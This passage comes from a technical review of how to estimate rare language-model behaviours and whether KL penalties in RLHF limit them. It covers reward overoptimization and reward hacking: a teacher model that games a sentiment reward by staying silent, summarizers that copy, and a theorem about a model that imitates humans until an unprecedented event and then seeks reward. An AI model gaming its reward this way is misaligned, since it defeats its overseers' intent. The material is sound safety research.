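Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. They used GPT-2 Small, a base model with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 2.6 billion. (They call whichever model they are measuring the "base model", even if it is instruction-tuned.) In most of the events, a given token had to appear somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. To get a reference value for such an event, one can take ordinary samples and add up the model's probability of writing the token at each position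 before it first appears. This works even if the token never appears in the samples. About a million samples gave reference values with errors of roughly 1% even for the rarest events.

The table shows how many texts each method needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. The figures in the last column include training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Texts, Iterative Unalignment | Texts, direct sampling | Gain in compute |
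|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 349 | 87 million | 1,750× |
| One token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,103 | 92 million | 949× |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,152 | 2.4 million | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,096 | 0.8 million | 11× |
| Three common tokens in order, within 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 96 | 1,156 | 0.017× |

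The gain is very large for rare single tokens, but for the common event in the last row, training the copy made the method use about 60 times as much compute as counting. Gains were also generally smaller on Gemma.

With 128 texts per estimate after training, the 95th-percentile error on the rarest GPT-2 events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. An event with a true probability of 10⁻⁸ could be estimated at anywhere from about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. That is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to tell whether fine-tuning made a rare behavior five times as common.

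These events are much simpler than a behavior such as deceiving a user. The longest texts had 50 tokens, and the score for a single token matches the event almost exactly. In a preliminary test, errors grew as that match weakened. The researchers also warn that evenly spread weights can't prove the copy has found every way an event can happen.

### Other estimators

Yang, Mittal and colleagues also tried a method by Dorman and colleagues (2026), which cuts a text at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and favors rewrites with a higher score. With 1.4 times the compute, it did well on two events with probabilities above 10⁻⁵ but never produced any of the three rarer ones.

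*PosteriorBench* tests the proposals. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts, which gave them real instances of behaviors with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁵. They then measured how far each proposal's instances were from the real ones. In one task, the model has a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ probability of swearing when a user asks what "get sandbagged" means. A proposal fine-tuned on real instances came within 3.1 nats of the real ones, while the best of a set of system prompts was 25 nats away. A steered model reached the benchmark's cap of 50 nats and wrote mostly gibberish.

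By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a distance of 25 nats would require some 80 billion samples, while direct sampling produces a hit about once every 18,000 samples. The fine-tuned proposal was far better, but building it took 3.7 million runs of the model. Direct sampling with that many runs would have given about 200 hits and an estimate accurate to 7%. Xun and colleagues blended some proposals with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, and this reduced the distance for every method they blended. But none of the methods they tested gave accurate estimates with little compute. Steering may do better on harmful requests because the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses, whereas a swear word can appear anywhere. The benchmark gives methods only a yes or a no for each response, so it doesn't test approaches like Iterative Unalignment that rely on a graded score.

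*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts lead a model to give very long or repetitive answers, without using likelihood ratios. Its method, RARETRAP, generates random prompts and has the model answer each one with its most probable tokens. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, varies them to find others whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, and half of the answers after that pass the final threshold, the estimated frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.0005.

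This method doesn't multiply weights over tokens. It also doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate. But the method estimates a share of prompts, whereas the others estimate a share of the possible outputs for one prompt. A program assembled the prompts as strings of tokens, using a second model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially with the choice of that second model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

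### Definitions, judges and prompts

Unlike the other two measures, behavior probability requires someone to decide which outputs belong in S. The base probability of S may be e⁻⁵¹⁰⁰ if S contains only one exact proof of 10,000 tokens, but 8% if it contains every correct proof of the same theorem. Because anyone can make an output look unprecedented by narrowing the definition or ordinary by widening it, researchers should fix the definition before they look at the outputs.

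A behavior is easy to define when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and pass@k is a measure that relies on such a check. In other cases, the definition is partly arbitrary. Xun and colleagues count a response as profane if it contains one particular swear word. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if a judge model scores it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both rules are clear and repeatable, but a different word or cutoff would give a different probability.

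Judges also make mistakes, and for rare behaviors false alarms matter more than missed cases. If a judge misses half of all real cases, the estimate is too low by a factor of two. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, and the true probability is the 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ from the third case, there are about 6,000 false alarms for every real hit. In the experiment with 10,000 answers per request, that error rate alone would give 63% of the requests at least one "harmful" answer. The figure for Olmo was only 18%, so the judge probably had a lower false-alarm rate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, part of the 74% for Llama could be false alarms, and checking the flagged answers by hand would show whether it is.

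Finally, how often a behavior occurs can depend heavily on the prompt. In Xun and colleagues' samples, Qwen3.5-0.8B used an em dash in 0.4% of its responses to a request for major social networking tools and in 7.9% of its responses to "what if lightning cures you". The probability of mentioning ChatGPT varied by a factor of 360 between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and a 28% chance for the worst rewording, "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?"

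The lower of these two figures is too small to confirm by direct sampling, so the real gap may be smaller than a factor of two million. But even if the true value were 0.0003, the highest rate consistent with finding no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, the rewording would have made a harmful answer about 900 times as likely. Someone comparing a base model's rate on one wording with a fine-tuned model's rate on another could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the training.

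## What a KL budget in RLHF does and does not limit

For years, the standard way to limit drift in RLHF was to penalize the KL divergence from a reference model. The size of the KL budget alone is a poor guide to whether the penalty also keeps the trained model safe, as many researchers hoped it would. A divergence of ten nats can come from a thousand slight changes of wording, or from the model always doing something that the reference model does once in 22,000 outputs.

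### The objective and its optimum

RLHF needs some limit because its reward model only approximates what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, in which β sets how much reward each nat costs:

average over y drawn from F of reward(y) − β × KL(F ‖ B)

In this section, B is the reference model, which is often a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint rather than the base model. The reward model usually scores a finished answer once, while the training program subtracts β times the log ratio at every token. These deductions add up to β times the log-likelihood ratio of the whole answer.

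Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the distribution that maximizes this objective:

F*(y) = B(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives reward(y) = β × (log F*(y) − log B(y) + log Z). Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(F ‖ F*). Since β log Z is constant and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when F equals F*.

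Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and F* is the posterior, which training is meant to approximate. The penalty keeps a variety of answers in the optimum; without it, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. The Bayesian reading also separates two ways for RLHF to fail: the reward may define the wrong target, or training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues concede that this reading gives little help with practical settings such as β.

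The choice of β matters a great deal because the reward is divided by β inside an exponential. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) scaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's own texts, and set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If the reference model gives two summaries the same probability and one scores a standard deviation higher, then at the optimum the higher-scoring one is 22,000 times as probable as the other with a β of 0.1, and 3 × 10¹⁴ times as probable with a β of 0.03.

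*GARDO* (2025), a study of diffusion models, makes the same point in general terms. When the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, the reward alone determines which one the fine-tuned model favors. If the reward model ranks them wrongly, the penalty does not correct the ranking.

### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let the program adjust β as training went on:

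error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the KL has reached 15, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Doubling β at that rate takes 35 adjustments. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive story continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones, all only 24 tokens long. The penalty kept the outputs varied and within the range where the reward model was accurate. It was also part of the task, because the labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

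This kind of controller responds to drift after it has happened. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control in which the reward began to fall midway through. The paper attributes this to the model having moved so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighed the reward. Lambert notes that practitioners later mostly went back to a small fixed β or used no KL penalty.

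A KL budget also limits drift only from the reference model it is measured against. *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describe training in several rounds, where each round takes the latest model as its new reference. The sum of the limits on each round does not limit the KL from the original model. In an earlier example, a behavior's probability rose from 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to one output in 1,000 with a KL of 0.01 nats. If a second round then selected only outputs with that behavior, its KL would be 6.9 nats. The KL from the original model would be 17.9 nats, more than twice the sum of the two rounds.

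### Ten nats over 50 tokens and over 5,000

A KL budget of 10 nats, spread evenly, allows 0.2 nats per token over 50 tokens and 0.002 over 5,000. If the base model finds two words equally likely, 0.2 nats is enough for the fine-tuned model to choose one of them about 80% of the time, but 0.002 nats is enough for only about 53%. A reader might notice such a preference in the short answer but would surely miss it in the long one.

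However, both budgets allow the same amount of selection among the base model's responses. Training can put all 10 nats of drift into the first sentence rather than spread them evenly across the response.

In F*, the log-likelihood ratio of an answer is its reward divided by β, minus a constant for that prompt, so a long and a short answer with the same reward have the same ratio, and the penalty doesn't depend on length itself. But a habit that recurs throughout the text adds more to the penalty in a long answer. Suppose the habit adds 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.1. The added penalty is then 0.05 units of reward over 50 tokens and 5 units over 5,000. If the habit raises the reward by 1 unit, the gain exceeds the added penalty in the short answer but not in the long one. A per-token penalty with a fixed β therefore pushes the model to change less at each token in long answers. Until training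 removes the habit, the penalty also gives the model an unintended incentive to write less.

If a program averages the log ratios over tokens instead of adding them, a fixed limit allows a larger total for longer answers. A limit of 0.002 nats per token allows 0.1 nats for an answer of 50 tokens, 10 nats for 5,000 tokens and 100 for 50,000. Very long answers also make a small total hard to measure. At the rate that Ma and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B, rounding differences between two programs come to 3.2 nats over 5,000 tokens, almost a third of a 10-nat budget.

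### What best-of-n costs

Best-of-n sampling improves answers without any training. A program draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate its KL divergence from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model can be derived by ranking all possible answers by reward on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n samples falls at u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so its log ratio to the base model is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under that density, log u averages −1/n, which gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. If some answers are identical or have tied rewards, the KL is lower, so in general the formula gives an upper limit.

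| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Always choosing from the top 0.1% of answers would use 6.9 nats of the KL budget. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers uses about one nat less because it misses the top 0.1% in 37% of cases.

Best-of-n sampling can't make a behavior more than n times as common as it is in the reference model, because at least one of the n samples has to show it. Other methods lack this safety property, even at the same KL. In the table, the best of 1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats. If the reference model does something once in a billion outputs, the best of 1,000 does it at most once in a million. A model trained to 5.9 nats by another method could do it in 31% of its outputs, because the KL limits only the average log ratio.

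### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the initial model. This is expected while the changes are small, because the reward then grows in proportion to the shift in probabilities, while the KL grows with the square of that shift. In the earlier two-word example, doubling the shift, to 64% instead of 57%, raises the KL about fourfold, to 0.040 nats.

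The reward in that relation came from the same reward model that training was maximizing. Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happened to actual quality. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-type models, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against the proxies.

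The proxy score kept rising, while the score from the large "gold" model rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL, the researchers fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × log d)

The constants a and c differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2c), and more selection beyond that point makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000.

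*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the win rate from declining.

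None of this tells a developer where to set the budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons M behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most:

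σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit of σ√(2K), where K is the KL budget, holds however good the reward model is. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data gives no reason to prefer any answer outside that set. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks fitting the reward model's errors.

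Because the suggested budget grows logarithmically with the amount of data, doubling the data raises it by only 0.7 nats. In the largest experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. If the comparisons for one prompt were useless for all others, pM would be 300 and the suggested budget about 5.7 nats. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the budget would be 12.6 nats. The square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measurements. However, the measurements covered only best-of-n and direct reweighting of the reference model's answers, both of which use KL very efficiently.

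### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, and its gold score started to decline at a higher KL. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model because its KL grows only with log n. PPO updates the model repeatedly, each time starting from the last version, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

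The formula from Aouad and colleagues shows roughly how much of a run's KL didn't go toward raising the reward. At 5.9 nats, no method can raise a normally distributed reward by more than 3.4 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples uses about that much KL and raises the reward by 3.2 standard deviations on average, so nearly all of its KL goes toward the reward. At 100 nats, the limit is 14 standard deviations. A run that reaches 100 nats and raises the reward by only three has used most of its KL on changes that the reward didn't require.

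Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a model raise the KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak. KL was much more informative within a single method. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL.

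### The case for a KL budget as a safety measure

A reward model is most accurate on texts like those in its training data. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the reference model keeps its outputs similar to those texts, and if it drifts slowly, developers have time to collect judgments on the new outputs. Ziegler and colleagues collected such judgments on summaries, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run.

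In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on a KL budget, but they still prefer it to a limit on total variation distance. With a total variation limit of 0.1, training can move 10% of the probability to the highest-scoring behavior, even if the reference model never shows that behavior. A finite KL budget prevents this because any behavior with zero probability under the reference model must stay at zero. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but the KL penalty still becomes large when the fine-tuned model often writes texts that were extremely improbable under the reference model.

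*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also proves a theorem in favor of the penalty. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the two are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the optimal model's utility grow without bound.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL that a run had reached. A stronger penalty limited how far the model drifted and made the gold score level off earlier, much as if they had stopped training sooner. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

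Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models learned to copy despite a KL penalty. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Copying had some benefit, since 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before fine-tuning. But the researchers suspected that labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy, and the penalty didn't prevent the models from exploiting this.

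### The lifetime-KL theorem

Cohen and colleagues point out that a reference model only predicts what people would do. Training on human text aims for a small KL(humans ‖ reference), and RLHF limits KL(F ‖ reference), where F is the fine-tuned model. Keeping both small doesn't limit KL(F ‖ humans). Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.1%. If F is identical to the reference model, KL(F ‖ reference) is zero but KL(F ‖ humans) is infinite.

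The theorem is about an idealized reference model that predicts human actions by Solomonoff induction, which averages over all possible programs and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The theorem treats everything the fine-tuned model will ever do as one sequence with a single KL budget.

The proof pairs each program in the average with a modified copy that, once event E has happened, stops imitating people and searches for actions with nearly the highest possible reward. If the modification adds Δ bits, the copy's starting weight is the original's multiplied by 2^(−Δ). The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of human data in which E never happens can change the ratio of their weights. When E first happens, the reward-seeking copies therefore hold a share of at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. By the earlier limit for mixtures, a model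 that acts like them from then on has a KL of at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

Adding 40 bits would use at most 28 nats of the KL budget, whether the model goes on to take a thousand actions or a billion. The model can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs and save its whole budget for that moment. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

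The theorem shows that such a model exists within the budget, but training might never find it. The required Δ is hard to estimate. It includes the lengths of descriptions of the event and the reward, which could be short, plus a term that depends on how probable the model's history was. No real language model performs Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model.

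In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a teacher and a student exchange messages. Mixtral writes the student's lines, and a copy fine-tuned with PPO writes the teacher's. A sentiment classifier scores the student's replies, and more positive replies earn a higher reward. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain a successful strategy or so strong that training never got started. They then built a hard limit into the model, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

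The teacher learned to send empty messages because they tend to produce empty replies from the student, which count as neutral and receive half of the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few empty messages. After that, the base Mixtral model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it added very little KL. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more messages. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the teacher was silent less consistently.

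GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat model's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat model's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, though they didn't count such cases in any data. When they doubled the length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget fixed, the KL per token halved, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

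This is good evidence that a small KL budget can allow a lasting change in behavior. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's more alarming scenario, because staying silent is a crude strategy and the model neither waited for an unprecedented event nor searched for the best plan. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious reference model, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build one. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible predictor assigns to it, and ask a human for help when the predictors disagree.

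### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues identify a different weakness, which arises if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They consider the case where the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that in this case, for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some model reaches that average reward within that budget.

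Fine-tuning that raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average reward. If the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, then at a threshold of 1,000 the fine-tuned model must exceed it in 1% of outputs, which gives a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.15 nats. At a threshold of one million, it needs to do so in only one output in 100,000, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the reference model exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence is nearly 10 nats at any high threshold.

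If the huge rewards are errors and true utility has a light tail, average utility barely changes while the proxy reward rises sharply. Almost all outputs are the same as before, and a tiny fraction exploit the reward model.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with two open reward models. They used the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by 0.02.

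The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't exclude larger errors. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out this failure but not reward hacking in general. Gao and colleagues saw quality decline, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward depend on true quality. That would break the independence assumption in their favorable theorem, so a KL penalty could fail even when the errors have light tails.

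### Wording and plans

Some alignment researchers have argued in online discussions that the KL penalty acts mainly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish but still allows a model to write long, fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the reference model chooses a bad plan in one answer out of 1,000 and then carries it out in ordinary prose. Always choosing that plan adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, once per answer. A change in style that adds 0.01 nats per token adds 50 nats over 5,000 tokens. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 units of reward for the plan and 5 for the style, so training has a much stronger incentive to undo the change in style. The silent teacher and the copied summaries fit the same pattern, since the text stayed probable once the model had settled on its strategy.

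The KL penalty applies to whole plans as well as single tokens. Consistently following a plan that the reference model follows once in 10²⁰ answers adds about 46 nats to the KL divergence, and if each step is improbable even given the previous ones, the penalties add up. The penalty does least to limit bad behavior that the reference model already produces now and then. Many training programs make this problem worse by differentiating the penalty token by token, which ignores the later effects of an early choice.

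### Recent recipes without a penalty

During this dispute, many developers of reasoning models stopped using the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and recent Olmo models as examples. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers left it out to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In the TMax recipe for terminal agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version sets β to zero.

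Some programs still record the KL. Lambert shows a run that trained OLMo-2-7B directly from the base model with β set to zero. Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. Here the KL is only a diagnostic, and a very large value usually points to a bug or a broken model. Programs without a reference model, like Kimi's, can't record it during training.

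One reason for the change is that a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a model of human preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, likewise say that verifiable rewards allow much longer training. Another reason is that agents now take many turns, and the more urgent problem is the gap between the model being trained and the one that generated the training texts. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and increasingly unstable beyond 10. Developers now use trust regions against this gap. These limit each update, but many small updates can still take the model any distance from where it started.

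### What evidence would decide the question

A budget that guarantees good behavior for every possible model would have to be extremely small. Suppose the reference model shows some bad behavior in one output out of 10,000, and developers want to be certain that the rate stays below 1%. The inequality between KL and behavior probability then requires a sequence KL below 0.036 nats, which is less than can result from drawing two samples and keeping the better one. Useful training runs exceed this, so whether a budget limits behavior in practice depends on which of the permitted models training produces.

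The most direct test of whether sequence KL controls a behavior would be to train several models to the same sequence KL on the same task, using different penalties and optimizers, and measure how often each model shows a behavior defined in advance. If the rates differ widely, KL doesn't control the behavior. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of parameter updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. Keeping the updates within directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking. This suggests that direction matters as well as distance, and repeating the comparison at equal KL would separate the two.

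A second test would compare a KL budget with penalties for specific behaviors. In Baldo and colleagues' method, a language model periodically reads the outputs, identifies bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes penalties for them. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests, and these habits spread to most responses. Adding the penalties suppressed the habits and allowed longer training. If a KL budget kept the same habits equally rare at the same quality, that would be strong evidence in its favor.

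Either test should also vary the output length and the amount of training, and estimate beforehand how often the reference model shows the behavior. A useful budget would keep the behavior rare as answers get longer and optimization gets stronger. In the small silent teacher example, a budget of 20 nats failed to do this, since a longer conversation made the silence more frequent. Nobody has shown whether the same happens with the rewards and much longer outputs of current reasoning models.

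## How to read likelihood ratios for long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer, and a trace often runs to thousands of tokens. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use the base model's existing ones more reliably. Part of the dispute is about how probable the trained model's traces are under the base model.

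### The perplexity argument

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, picked two problems at random from AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with SimpleRL each wrote 16 responses to each problem, and OpenAI's o1 wrote 8. The researchers then calculated the perplexity of the responses under the base model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × log B(y))

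A perplexity of 1.5 means an average negative log-probability of 0.41 nats per token, as if the base model had given every token a probability of two thirds. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range covered by the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses, and that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution.

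Two problems are a small sample, but larger studies found the same pattern. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) used 16 traces per problem on several benchmarks and found that their perplexity under the base model fell as RLVR training continued. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, scored responses to the 500 problems of MATH500 under Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained model's responses clustered at the most probable end and were less spread out than the base model's. The measurement is probably sound for these models, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

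### A run of 1,000 heads

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, a typical run has about 600 heads and an average negative log-probability of 0.67 nats per toss, which is a perplexity of 1.96. A run of 1,000 heads has an average of only 0.51 nats, which is a perplexity of 1.67. The probability of that run is only about e⁻⁵¹¹, so the perplexity argument is wrong to infer that a sequence is likely to be produced because its perplexity is low.

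The all-heads run is the most probable single run, but it lies outside the typical set, which contains about e⁶⁷³ runs.

Now let this coin be the base model, and let another coin be the fine-tuned model. Perplexity under the base coin depends both on how different the two coins are and on how varied the second coin's runs are. To get the KL divergence, one has to subtract the second coin's own entropy:

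KL per token = average of −log B per token in F's text − entropy of F per token

| Fine-tuned coin's chance of heads | Average −log B (nats) | Own entropy (nats) | KL per toss (nats) | KL over 1,000 tosses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 20 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.022 | 22 |
| 80% | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.092 | 92 |
| 100% | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 511 |

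From 60% upward, perplexity under the base coin falls while the KL divergence rises. The 50% and 70% coins have drifted about equally far, but compared with the base coin's own runs, perplexity is higher for the 50% coin and lower for the 70% coin.

For a single trace, the correction requires the perplexity under both models:

log F(y)/B(y) = T × (log of perplexity under B − log of perplexity under F)

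The correction could be large for the models that Yue and colleagues tested. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, they report an output entropy of about 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for the trained one at the same temperature. If the AIME responses had similar entropies, in nats per token, and the trained model's text averaged 0.23 nats per token under the base model, the sequence KL over 1,000 tokens would be 10 nats. With an average of 0.40, it would be 180 nats. Both averages are below 0.47, so the perplexity finding is compatible with either.

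Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can also hide a single step that the base model would almost never take. A step with a probability of one in 500 million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 2%, and slightly more predictable wording elsewhere would cancel the increase. RLVR rarely promotes very improbable tokens, but *Sparse but Critical* points out that the few it does promote may matter.

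High perplexity under the base model isn't a safe sign of newly discovered ways of reasoning either. *SAGE* (2026) treats it as one, and finds more high-perplexity responses from its own training method on two AIME geometry problems. But the 50% coin's runs also have a higher perplexity than the base coin's, simply because the 50% coin is more random.

### Sharpening the base model without training

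If RLVR only raised the probability of texts that were already probable under the base model, the same gains should be achievable without training. Karan and Du tested this with power sampling, which aims to sample each text y with probability proportional to B(y)⁴. The method repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% achieved with reinforcement learning.

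The same sharpening would turn the 60% coin into one that lands heads 84% of the time. Over 1,000 tosses, the KL divergence from the original coin would be 130 nats, even though sharpening only increased the coin's existing bias. A large log-likelihood ratio can therefore come from sharpening alone. Similarly, a text can have low perplexity even if the base model would never write it.

On harder problems, sharpening seems to explain less. Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on three base models. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and on AIME, it was no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. This suggests that the trained models do more than favor probable texts. However, the sampler may have worked badly on long answers, since the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

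### What pass@k adds

Yue and colleagues have stronger evidence than perplexity. They gave base and trained models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct. All correct solutions count, whatever their wording, so pass@k measures a behavior rather than a text. If a model solves a problem with probability b per attempt, then:

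pass@k = 1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

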